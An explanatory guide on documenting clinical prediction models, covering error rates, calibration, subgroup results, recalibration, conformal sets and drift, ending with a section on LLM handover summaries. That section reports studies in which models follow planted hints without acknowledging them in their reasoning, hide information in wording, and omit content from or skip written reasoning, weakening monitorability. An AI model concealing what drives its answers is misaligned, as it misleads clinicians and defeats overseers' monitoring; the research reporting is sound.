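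*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the first Epic model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. It counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within six hours. The model missed 85% of the sepsis cases, yet the study's counts give it an accuracy of 93%, compared with 97% for a model that never raises an alert.

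AUC avoids this problem because it compares patients who have the condition with patients who don't, however rare the condition is. But it measures only how well the model ranks patients. If the provider divided all the hospital model's scores by 100, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but no patient would reach the threshold of 0.30.

A model card should report AUC, but always with the error rates at the threshold in use. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that AUC does what it is meant to do, but that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. They disagree with researchers who call AUC misleading for rare conditions. Those researchers prefer measures that ignore patients the model correctly rules out, but Van Calster and colleagues argue that these patients matter in medicine.

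When a model produces a new score every few minutes, its AUC and its ratio of false to true alerts depend on whether the tester counts hospitalizations or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second Epic model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations. When they used one score per hospitalization, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they followed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

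The first method makes the model look better because it takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began and ignores earlier false alarms for the same patient. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, so they had less time to trigger a false alarm. The second method better reflects how nurses experience the alerts, but the first may suit a hospital that only wants a daily list of patients to watch. The card should name the method and describe any rule for muting repeat alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting them for eight hours cut the hourly AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

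Van Calster and colleagues recommend adding a measure that takes the cost of errors into account, such as net benefit. If the scores are true probabilities, a threshold of 0.30 means that the hospital accepts up to seven false alarms for every three patients it catches. Each false alarm therefore cancels three sevenths of a caught patient:

$$80 - 90 \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 41 \text{ per 1,000 patients}$$

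The alert is worth as much as catching 41 patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. On the same scale, never raising an alert scores 0 and raising one for every patient scores −286. On these figures, the alert is useful despite its unimpressive accuracy.

### How uncertain is 80%?

The card's interval for the alert's sensitivity, 71% to 87%, is a Wilson interval, which comes from this formula:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

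Here *p̂* is the measured sensitivity, 0.80, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The number of patients, *n*, is 100 rather than 1,000, because the 900 who stayed well provide no information about sensitivity. The formula gives 0.789 ± 0.078, or about 71% to 87%.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, *p̂* plus or minus a margin, but it is unreliable for small groups. If the alert caught all 20 of 20 patients, that formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, wrongly implying no uncertainty. The Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

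A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error in one test. The interval for the second Epic model's AUC was 0.81 to 0.83 at Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth. Both are very narrow, but neither would have helped the other hospital predict its own result.

### What a card may claim about groups

Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients who deteriorated were aged 80 or over, and that the alert caught 16 of them. That is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. The alert also caught 80% of the younger patients (64 of 80), with a narrower interval of about 70% to 87%.

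The provider must not write "The alert works equally well at all ages". Combining the two groups' confidence intervals (a technique called Newcombe's method) shows that the alert's sensitivity for older patients could plausibly be from 23 percentage points lower to 16 points higher. "We found no significant difference" is true, but readers may still conclude that the alert works equally well for both groups. An honest entry would be: "The alert caught 16 of 20 patients aged 80 or over and 64 of 80 younger patients. This test was too small to rule out a much lower sensitivity in the older group."

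To claim equal performance, the provider should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, perhaps 5 points, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. Even measuring the older group's sensitivity alone to within 5 points would require about 250 older patients who deteriorated, or about 2,500 tested if one in ten deteriorates.

These invented results for combinations of age and sex add up to the same totals:

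| Patients caught | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 34 of 40 (85%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| 80 or over | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Total | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

A card that reported results separately by age and by sex would show a detection rate of 80% in every group, even though the alert missed four of the ten older women. With only ten patients, the interval for older women runs from 31% to 83%, so this result is a reason to collect more data rather than proof of a fault. The provider should also state how many groups it checked, because among 20 or 30 groups a few will look bad by chance.

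Group results should include error rates at the threshold, because a model can have a higher AUC for one group yet miss a larger share of that group's cases. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the Epic model's AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. At a threshold of 25, however, it caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older one. The model ranked the younger patients well but gave most of them low scores. The audit by Wong and colleagues found no major disparities by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with sepsis rates, but it compared AUCs, so it could have missed a gap like this.

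Groups with very few cases can produce absurd figures. Dutta and colleagues' results include 1,397 obstetric admissions with a single case of sepsis. The AUC for this group was 0.04 under one definition and 0.80 under another. The interval for the second figure, 0.78 to 0.81, looks precise only because the method reuses the same patients, and only one of them had sepsis. For such a group, the card should give the count and leave out the percentage.

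### Writing a limitation that a hospital can act on

A useful statement of a limitation gives the condition, the effect and its size, the evidence, and what to do. "Performance may vary when data are missing" is true of almost every model, and a nurse can't act on it. The first example below comes from the second Epic model and includes suggested actions. The other example is invented.

| | Epic's sepsis model, version 2 | Hospital alert |
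|---|---|---|
| Condition | First hour of care, with no blood count result yet | Patients taking beta blockers, which slow the heart |
| Effect and size | No reliable score; 10% to 30% of sepsis cases arose in this period | Caught 21 of 35 patients who deteriorated (60%), compared with 59 of 65 others (91%) |
| Evidence | Epic's own tests found the scores too variable; Wong and colleagues counted the cases at four health systems | The provider's test of January to March 2026; intervals 44% to 74% and 81% to 96% |
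| What to do | Screen for sepsis in the usual way; check how quickly the laboratory returns blood counts | Do not treat a low score as reassuring; show a note beside the score |

The 10% to 30% in the first example is the share of cases affected, not an error rate, and a card should make this clear. A hospital can then work out how many of its own patients the limitation affects. If its laboratory returns most blood counts within half an hour, the number will be small. A hospital with a slow laboratory may need a separate screening procedure.

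Any action the provider recommends for a limitation also has to be one that staff can take. "Use with caution" is too vague to follow, and a nurse with a dozen patients can't realistically "verify all inputs before relying on the score". If the provider knows of no remedy, it should say so, because the hospital may then decide not to use the alert for the affected patients.

### Known failures, untested conditions and forbidden uses

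Many cards put every kind of warning into one list, but a hospital has to respond to them differently.

| Type | What the provider knows | Example for the hospital alert | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure | Tests showed worse results | Patients on beta blockers | Follow the instructions for that limitation |
| Untested condition | No results, or too few to be useful | Pregnant patients; the test included three | Run the model on them without showing staff the scores, and compare the scores with outcomes |
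| Forbidden use | The provider does not support the use, whatever the results | Deciding who can leave intensive care | Do not use it for this |

If the card lists pregnancy as a limitation without saying whether the provider measured a problem or had too little data to test for one, a hospital may assume that the provider measured a problem, or that any problem must be small because the card gives no figure. NIST suggests that organisations document the risks they will not measure and explain why. The card could do the same for conditions the provider did not adequately test: "Our test included only three pregnant patients, too few to give a result, because the hospital that supplied our data has no maternity ward."

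A provider that hasn't tested its system on children can reasonably forbid using it for them if the hospital can easily keep them out of the system. It is much less reasonable to forbid using the alert "when any vital sign is missing" if readings go missing every day and the screen shows a score anyway. In that case the provider should measure how much worse the scores are, or change the system so that it withholds them. Providers may be tempted to forbid any untested use instead, because that is cheaper than testing and shifts the blame to the hospital.

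The lists also need dates, because entries should move between them. If the provider later tests 2,000 pregnant patients and the alert misses half of those who deteriorate, pregnancy becomes a known failure. Hospitals already using the alert need to know this before the next version of the card comes out.

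## Saying what an output means where the model is used

The alert's sensitivity of 80% means that it flagged 80% of the patients who deteriorated. A nurse who sees a score of 0.50 doesn't yet know whether her patient will deteriorate. She needs to know what share of patients with that score deteriorate on her ward, and how to respond to the score. The provider's test gives part of the answer, and the hospital has to work out the rest.

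### What kind of output it is

| Kind of output | What the nurse can conclude | What she can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability: 0.50 | About half of patients with this score deteriorate within 24 hours | Which half this patient is in |
| Rank: 0.50 on a scale | This patient is at higher risk than one at 0.40 | How likely either is to deteriorate |
| Label: "high risk" | The score reached the threshold | Whether it was 0.31 or 0.95 |
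| Recommendation: "call a doctor" | Somebody has already weighed the risk against the cost of a call | How they weighed it |

Ranks are easy to mistake for probabilities. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, ranks patients with scores from 0 to 100, which look like percentages. In the four-site test by Wong and colleagues, only 25% of the Emory patients who reached the threshold of 37 developed sepsis.

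The period over which sepsis is counted matters as much as the scale. The team counted each score at or above Emory's threshold separately. Sepsis followed 4% of these scores within four hours and 14% at some point in the hospital stay.

The card should also state what the output leaves out. The hospital alert does not measure how severe a deterioration would be or whether treatment would prevent it. Its score estimates risk under usual care, because the model was trained on data from patients whom staff were already treating. A low score may partly reflect how promptly staff normally treat such patients, so it is not a reason to give a patient less care.

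### How often an alert is right

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are right. It depends on prevalence as well as on the model:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}$$

Suppose the hospital extends the alert to a ward for routine surgery, where only 2% of patients deteriorate. If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, the results per 1,000 patients are:

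| | Provider's test (10%) | Surgical ward (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Deteriorations among patients without an alert | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 4 of 886 (0.5%) |

A nurse who moves from one ward to the other will find that the same alert, which used to be right about half the time, is now right one time in seven. If nobody warns her, she may reasonably think it is broken.

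Sensitivity and specificity may change too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review in which about one in three of 23 meta-analyses showed a link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. If the alert followed that pattern, its specificity on the surgical ward would be about 91% to 94%, and its PPV 15% to 21%.

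Other differences between hospitals can outweigh the effect of prevalence. After exclusions, sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan (1.8% against 4.1%), but MetroHealth's PPV was higher (20% against 13%) because it had far fewer false alarms. The formula is useful for planning, but a hospital should use a local count instead as soon as it has one.

### What 0.50 becomes on another ward

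The PPV is an average over all alerts, so it doesn't apply to a score of 0.50 in particular. Suppose the model was calibrated in the provider's test, meaning that about half of the patients who scored 0.50 there deteriorated. If only prevalence differs on the surgical ward, the hospital can correct the score using odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

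$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of the new prevalence}}{\text{odds of the old prevalence}}$$

A probability of 0.50 has odds of 1. A prevalence of 10% has odds of 1/9, and one of 2% has odds of 1/49. The new odds are therefore 1 × (1/49) ÷ (1/9) = 9/49, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 0.16. By the same calculation, a patient on the surgical ward reaches a risk of 30% only at a score of 0.70.

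Banks use this correction too. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, explains that a lender often has an estimate of how many current borrowers will default long before it knows which ones. If the lender expects the default rate to rise from 5% to 10%, the correction raises a borrower's predicted risk from 20% to about 35%.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that patients who deteriorate look the same on both wards, as do patients who stay well, and that only the proportions of the two groups differ. Statisticians call this label shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) says the assumption holds in many clinical settings, where a disease causes the signs that the model reads. It distinguishes these from cases where the outcome follows from the patient's features, which often involve predicting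 when an event will happen. The hospital alert predicts a future event, so the assumption is doubtful there.

The surgical ward may have fewer patients with worrying readings. In that case, a patient with a given set of readings is in as much danger there as anywhere else. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines this as covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the risk for given inputs does not. The score of 0.50 would still mean a 50% risk, and lowering it to 0.16 would hide the patient's serious danger.

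The hospital can't tell from the two prevalence figures which situation it is in, but two checks help. First, it can compare the average score on the ward with the share of patients who deteriorate. If both are about 2%, the scores need no correction on average. Second, it can check whether the AUC has changed. Tasche shows that label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, so a clearly different AUC on the new ward rules out label shift, but an unchanged AUC doesn't prove that the correction is right.

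Where the assumption holds, the correction works well. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested a related method on 30 medical image tasks. They developed models on balanced data, then applied them to data in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration errors grew as the classes became less balanced, but an adjustment that needed only the new prevalence kept the errors close to zero. The team changed the balance by resampling, so nothing else differed, a condition that real hospitals cannot ensure. Godau and colleagues call a test on local data indispensable. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

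### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, the hospital groups past patients by score and compares each group's average score with the share who deteriorated. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here are invented results for 5,000 patients on the surgical ward:

| Score | Patients | Average score | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
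| Below 0.30 | 4,430 | 0.02 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 0.30 to 0.59 | 512 | 0.43 | 61 (12%) |
| 0.60 or more | 58 | 0.72 | 19 (33%) |

The model ranks these patients well but greatly overstates their risk. The scores average about 7%, although only 2% of the patients deteriorated.

The Brier score puts calibration and ranking into one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 if not:

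$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

If every patient in the table had her group's average score, the Brier score would be 0.029 (lower is better). Giving all 5,000 patients the same 2% risk would score 0.020, so the uncorrected scores are worse than a forecast that doesn't distinguish between patients. Replacing each group's score with the share of its patients who deteriorated would lower the Brier score to 0.017. Giving everyone 2% would be perfectly calibrated but useless to the nurse, so a card needs to report both calibration and AUC.

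A Brier score alone can also hide poor calibration. In *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model*, a model for deaths from septic shock scored 0.173 where it was developed and 0.165 elsewhere, a slight improvement, even though its calibration was worse. The study advises using the original model only to rank patients until a hospital has recalibrated it. A good AUC doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports an AUC close to 0.90 for a thyroid cancer model at a new hospital, where only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 predicted.

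### Recalibrating on local patients

The usual repair is Platt scaling, which keeps the model as it is and adjusts its scores:

$$\text{new log-odds} = a + b \times \text{old log-odds}$$

The intercept *a* moves all the scores up or down, and the slope *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. A model that is already calibrated has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The prevalence correction for the surgical ward is a special case, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of about −1.7. As long as the slope is positive, the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same.

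A hospital can do this without the vendor's help. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends that the hospital's own data team fit the two numbers on 6 to 12 months of past admissions, which requires only the scores and the outcomes. The models in that study ranked patients well, but their predicted risks were much too close together, with slopes between 2.78 and 3.53.

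Sometimes changing a model's intercept is enough to recalibrate it for a new population. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for a heart complication of Kawasaki disease. The complication affected 2.4% of patients in a Suzhou cohort and 9.7% in one from Fuzhou, and the researchers corrected the resulting miscalibration by changing only the intercept. Other models work better in new settings without adjustment. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for sepsis after surgery, describes one model that improved with local adaptation and another that stayed fairly stable without it.

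Small hospitals may have too few cases to recalibrate a model reliably. If patients deteriorate in 2% of a ward's 1,500 annual admissions, the ward has only 30 cases a year. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examined this problem at an academic hospital in Tennessee and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural areas. Such a hospital could pool data with similar wards, or treat the score as a rank and label it that way on the screen.

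The local data should also come from before the alert went live, or from a silent trial in which staff don't see the scores. Otherwise patients who recovered because of prompt treatment would count as false alarms, and recalibrating would lower the scores of the patients the alert had helped.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

The hospital can calculate a threshold from the costs of a miss and of a false alarm. If the patient's risk is *p*, failing to call a doctor has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Calling has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of a false alarm. Calling is better when:

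$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. The provider's default of 0.30 implies that a miss is only about 2.3 times as bad.

The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. If the surgical ward applied the 0.10 threshold to the uncorrected scores, and the odds correction held, nurses would call doctors at a true risk of 2%, as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm. To act at a true risk of 10%, the ward would need a threshold of about 0.38 on the uncorrected scale. Flores and colleagues point out that the model needn't be calibrated everywhere for this purpose, as long as patients above the threshold have a true risk higher than the threshold and those below it have a lower one.

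The harm counted against a miss should include only what a call could have prevented. If an early call helps only one in three of the patients who deteriorate, the ratio of nine to one falls to three to one and the threshold rises to 0.25. Clinicians and managers will disagree about such figures, which is a good reason to record the ratio they chose as well as the threshold.

Workload may also limit the choice of threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting it affect care. They aimed for a threshold that would keep the AI's recall rate at most two percentage points above the first human reader's. A limit like this is practical, but the card or the hospital's supplement should say that it reflects staffing rather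 than the best trade-off for patients.

### Showing uncertainty about one output

A provider might show the score as "0.50 (0.35 to 0.65)". Such an interval usually describes uncertainty about the risk, for instance because the training data included few similar patients. Staff may misread it as a range of outcomes, though the patient will either deteriorate or not. The card should state how the provider calculated the interval and whether it allows for differences between hospitals. Most intervals do not allow for them.

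Conformal prediction takes another approach and gives a set of possible answers. For the hospital alert, the set could contain "will deteriorate", "will stay well" or both, and both would mean that the model can't decide. The common "split" version works like this:

1. Set aside patients whom the model did not learn from, say 999 of them.
2. For each one, calculate how surprising the true outcome was, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
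3. To be right 90% of the time, sort these values and take the 900th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome that would be no more surprising than the cutoff.

The set will then contain the true outcome with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the model is, but a poor model gives less informative sets. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) notes that the guarantee assumes only exchangeability, which means roughly that if the new patients were shuffled in with the earlier ones, no one could tell which were new.

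The guarantee covers patients only on average. As with accuracy, a system could reach 90% in the provider's test by answering "will stay well" every time. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that average coverage doesn't imply coverage for each subgroup. Providers can calibrate separately for each outcome or group, if they have enough cases, and the card should say whether they did.

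The guarantee can also fail at a new hospital. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), the conformal sets from kidney disease models were meant to contain the correct answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 97% of patients in the original data, but for only 22% to 25% in a different population. Two of the models still gave a single, confident answer for at least 99% of the new patients, and it was wrong for about three quarters of them. A card that reports conformal sets should therefore state where the provider measured this coverage, and the hospital should measure it again.

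### Withholding an output

Sometimes it is most useful for a model to give no output, and the simplest rules for deciding when check the input. Google's mammography system does not process images below 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, cases with missing or extra views, or images of women with breast implants. Kelly and colleagues point out that the screening service must therefore keep a second human reader available. For the hospital alert, the rules might exclude anyone under 18 and any patient with a reading that is missing or more than four hours old.

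These rules won't catch a patient whose readings are each ordinary but form a combination absent from the model's training data. Some systems therefore also measure how uncertain the model is and pass doubtful cases to a person. Such a system can be safe but of little use if it passes on most cases. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) set an uncertainty limit meant to let through half of the images. On 614 images from a new dataset, only 20.5% passed, and after a further check the system sent 83.7% to a radiologist. It advised against a biopsy for six patients. None of them had cancer, but with so few cases the true share without cancer could be as low as 61%. A card for such a system should give the share of cases it passes to a person as well as its accuracy on the rest.

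When a score is missing, the screen should show why. A nurse may take a blank space to mean the patient is fine. A message such as "No score: blood pressure missing. Assess as usual" makes it clear what to do. NIST suggests warning users when a system is operating outside its limits and logging the inputs. The log would also show the hospital how often this happens.

### Who writes what

NIST's *Manage*, another part of the Playbook, advises telling those who acquire a system about its known limitations and the requirements for operating it safely. It also calls for ways to appeal, override and switch off the system. A shared sheet for the alert might look like this, with the hospital's column building on its record of context under MAP:

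| Item | Provider supplies | Hospital adds for the surgical ward |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Risk of death, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | About 16 in 100 patients with a score of 0.50 deteriorate |
| Prevalence | 10% in the test of January to March 2026 | 2% of 5,000 past patients |
| Threshold | Default of 0.30 | 0.38, treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm |
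| Withheld scores | None shown if a reading is missing or over four hours old | Assess the patient as usual and take the missing reading |
| Permitted actions | Supports a decision to call a doctor | Check the patient, then call; never skip a routine check because of a low score |
| Disagreement | A button for recording an override | A nurse may call whatever the score, and reports odd scores to a named person |
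| Next check | Notice of any new model version | March 1, 2027 |

The instruction about low scores is there because user tests have found overreliance. The sheet must also use a single scale. If the hospital displays recalibrated scores, the 0.50 becomes 0.16 and the threshold becomes 0.10. Any list of reasons on the screen must then explain 0.16 instead of 0.50.

A hospital may not be free to make all these changes. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends local calibration only where the product supports it and the law permits it. The hospital should ask about both before buying, because a vendor that locks the threshold has decided for the hospital how to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

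Many American hospitals already do some of this work. In a 2024 government survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI reported checking the accuracy of all or most of their models, but only 58% reported monitoring all or most of them after introducing them (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). The survey didn't establish how good the checks were. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI at all, and local evaluation was more common at larger hospitals and members of hospital systems.

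### When the guidance expires

Guidance that was right when the hospital wrote it can become wrong through drift, a gradual or sudden change in the patients, the equipment or the way staff work. Kelly and colleagues, for example, set the AI system's first thresholds using scans from about 2016. When they ran the system at the two London screening services in late 2023, it flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked the cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98.

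The team suspected several causes, including newer scanners, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more selective. In the earlier data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds. The AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which was within the two-point limit, and to 10.0% at the second, which was still more than five points above the human readers' rate there.

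They noticed the problem early because they watched the recall rate rather than waiting for cancer outcomes, which can take years. Loan defaults are also slow to appear, so a lender could watch its refusal rate. The hospital alert is easier to check because outcomes are known within a day, but a ward where one patient deteriorates each week will need months to tell a real change from chance.

An alarm from an automatic drift detector is a reason to compare scores with outcomes again, but it can't replace that comparison. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors flagged a shift in all eight. Conformal coverage fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others, and the size of the detected shift was almost no help in predicting how far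 coverage would fall.

The sheet therefore needs a date for the next check and a list of events that trigger an earlier one. The intensive care study recommends checking calibration every quarter and refitting the model when calibration leaves a range fixed in advance. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* adds that a retrained model, a new threshold or a change in how inputs reach the model should each prompt a review of the performance claims. For the alert, such changes would include a new brand of monitor or a switch from four-hourly to twice-daily readings. If March 1 passes without a check, the hospital should take "about 16 in 100" off the screen until someone has redone the count.

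## Large language models: what a card can say about generated text

The hospital can count how often the predicted event follows a score of 0.50 because the alert always produces the same kind of output. A large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, is harder to check. One customer may use it to summarise patients' records and another to summarise loan applications, and its developer may not have tested either use.

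Suppose a software firm builds a handover tool on such a model. The tool reads a patient's record and writes about a dozen statements for the nurse starting her shift. All results given for this tool are invented.

### Why one error rate is not enough

The firm runs the tool on 300 past patients, and nurses check its 3,600 statements against the records. They find 36 wrong statements, so the firm could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. But if each mistake is in a different summary, 12% of patients have a summary with an error.

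Neither figure includes omissions. A summary can contain 12 correct statements and still omit the beta blocker that makes the alert unreliable for this patient. If 24 of the 300 summaries left out something the nurses considered essential, the documentation should report that 8% separately. None of these figures would apply if the hospital started using the same model to answer questions about drug doses.

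Nurses can't rely on the wording of a generated handover summary to find mistakes, because a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found these models clearer than earlier versions. Clearer writing is welcome in a handover summary, but it is not evidence that the summary is correct.

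Results also depend on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including the firm's instructions, the patient's record and any question from the nurse. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions and added short hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in about a third of the runs with a written hint. A leading question from the nurse, such as "She isn't on a beta blocker, is she?", might have a similar effect.

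The summary also depends on the surrounding software. If the software gives the model only the latest 20 pages of a long record, the summary will omit a drug that appears only on earlier pages, however good the model is. The model's developer can't report this limit in its card, so the firm has to.

### The planted hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not describe what produced the answer, even if it looks like the explanation a nurse would want. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples influenced models' answers, although the written reasoning did not mention them.

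Later studies turned this into a standard test. Young's version has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint in favour of a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. The share of cases in which it does is the faithfulness rate.

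Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025. The reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and that of DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young found higher rates, from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model, with little relation to the model's size. The type of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
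| A professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contained the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

A note in a patient's record could influence a model in the same way as the professor hint. Suppose a junior doctor has written "probably a panic attack" in the record. The model repeats this conclusion but supports it with the patient's symptoms, without mentioning the note. The nurse may mistake the model's answer for an independent second opinion.

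The test's results depend heavily on how researchers set it up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain the difference. The scoring method also matters. On the same responses, the overall rate was 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with another method. A card that includes a faithfulness rate should therefore describe the hints and the judge.

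The card should also say which text the judge read. In a rougher keyword check, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A nurse who sees only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgments, so the firm should keep the reasoning where the developer provides it.

### How much unfaithful reasoning matters

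*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short account of a long calculation leaves things out, and an omission does not necessarily make the account false. Searching for mentions of the hint can also make reasoning look more faithful than it is, because a model may mention a hint that did not influence its answer.

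This is a fair criticism of the test as a general measure of faithfulness, but it is less reassuring on the ward. The nurse needs to know about the junior doctor's note because it decided the answer, so an explanation that omits the note is inadequate for her even if every sentence in it is true.

Written reasoning can still help reveal problems. If it contains "no medication list found, so assume none", the nurse or the firm has a good reason to check the summary. But sensible-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

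Readable reasoning may also be unfaithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed for the answer, but treats faithfulness as a separate matter.

The hint test can't find every kind of unfaithful reasoning either. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three kinds and a test for each:

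| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then produces a justification | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning acknowledges it |
| The model needs to write the steps to reach its answer, but they don't describe its calculation | Shorten or alter the steps and see whether the answer changes |
| The choice of words carries hidden information | Reword the steps and see whether performance drops |

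A firm can run the planted-hint test on any model it can send prompts to. The other two tests require access to the full reasoning and a way to edit it. Developers may withhold this access because competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, which also sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman want developers to give access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers, but that group might not include the firm behind a handover tool.

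### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

In late 2026, two groups reported that newer models depend less on written reasoning. One was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

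In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times for mathematics problems don't translate directly to medical records. Still, finding a drug in a patient's notes probably takes few steps, so a current model may not need to write any down. The steps that appear beside its answer may then have contributed nothing to it.

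Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use, but a lender could cause it by accident. If a lender tells a model never to mention applicants' ages, the model may leave them out of its reasoning but still use them. To find out, the lender has to change the age in otherwise identical applications and compare the results.

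Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written steps, and some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Later training by trial and reward, or on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over what its reasoning contained. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

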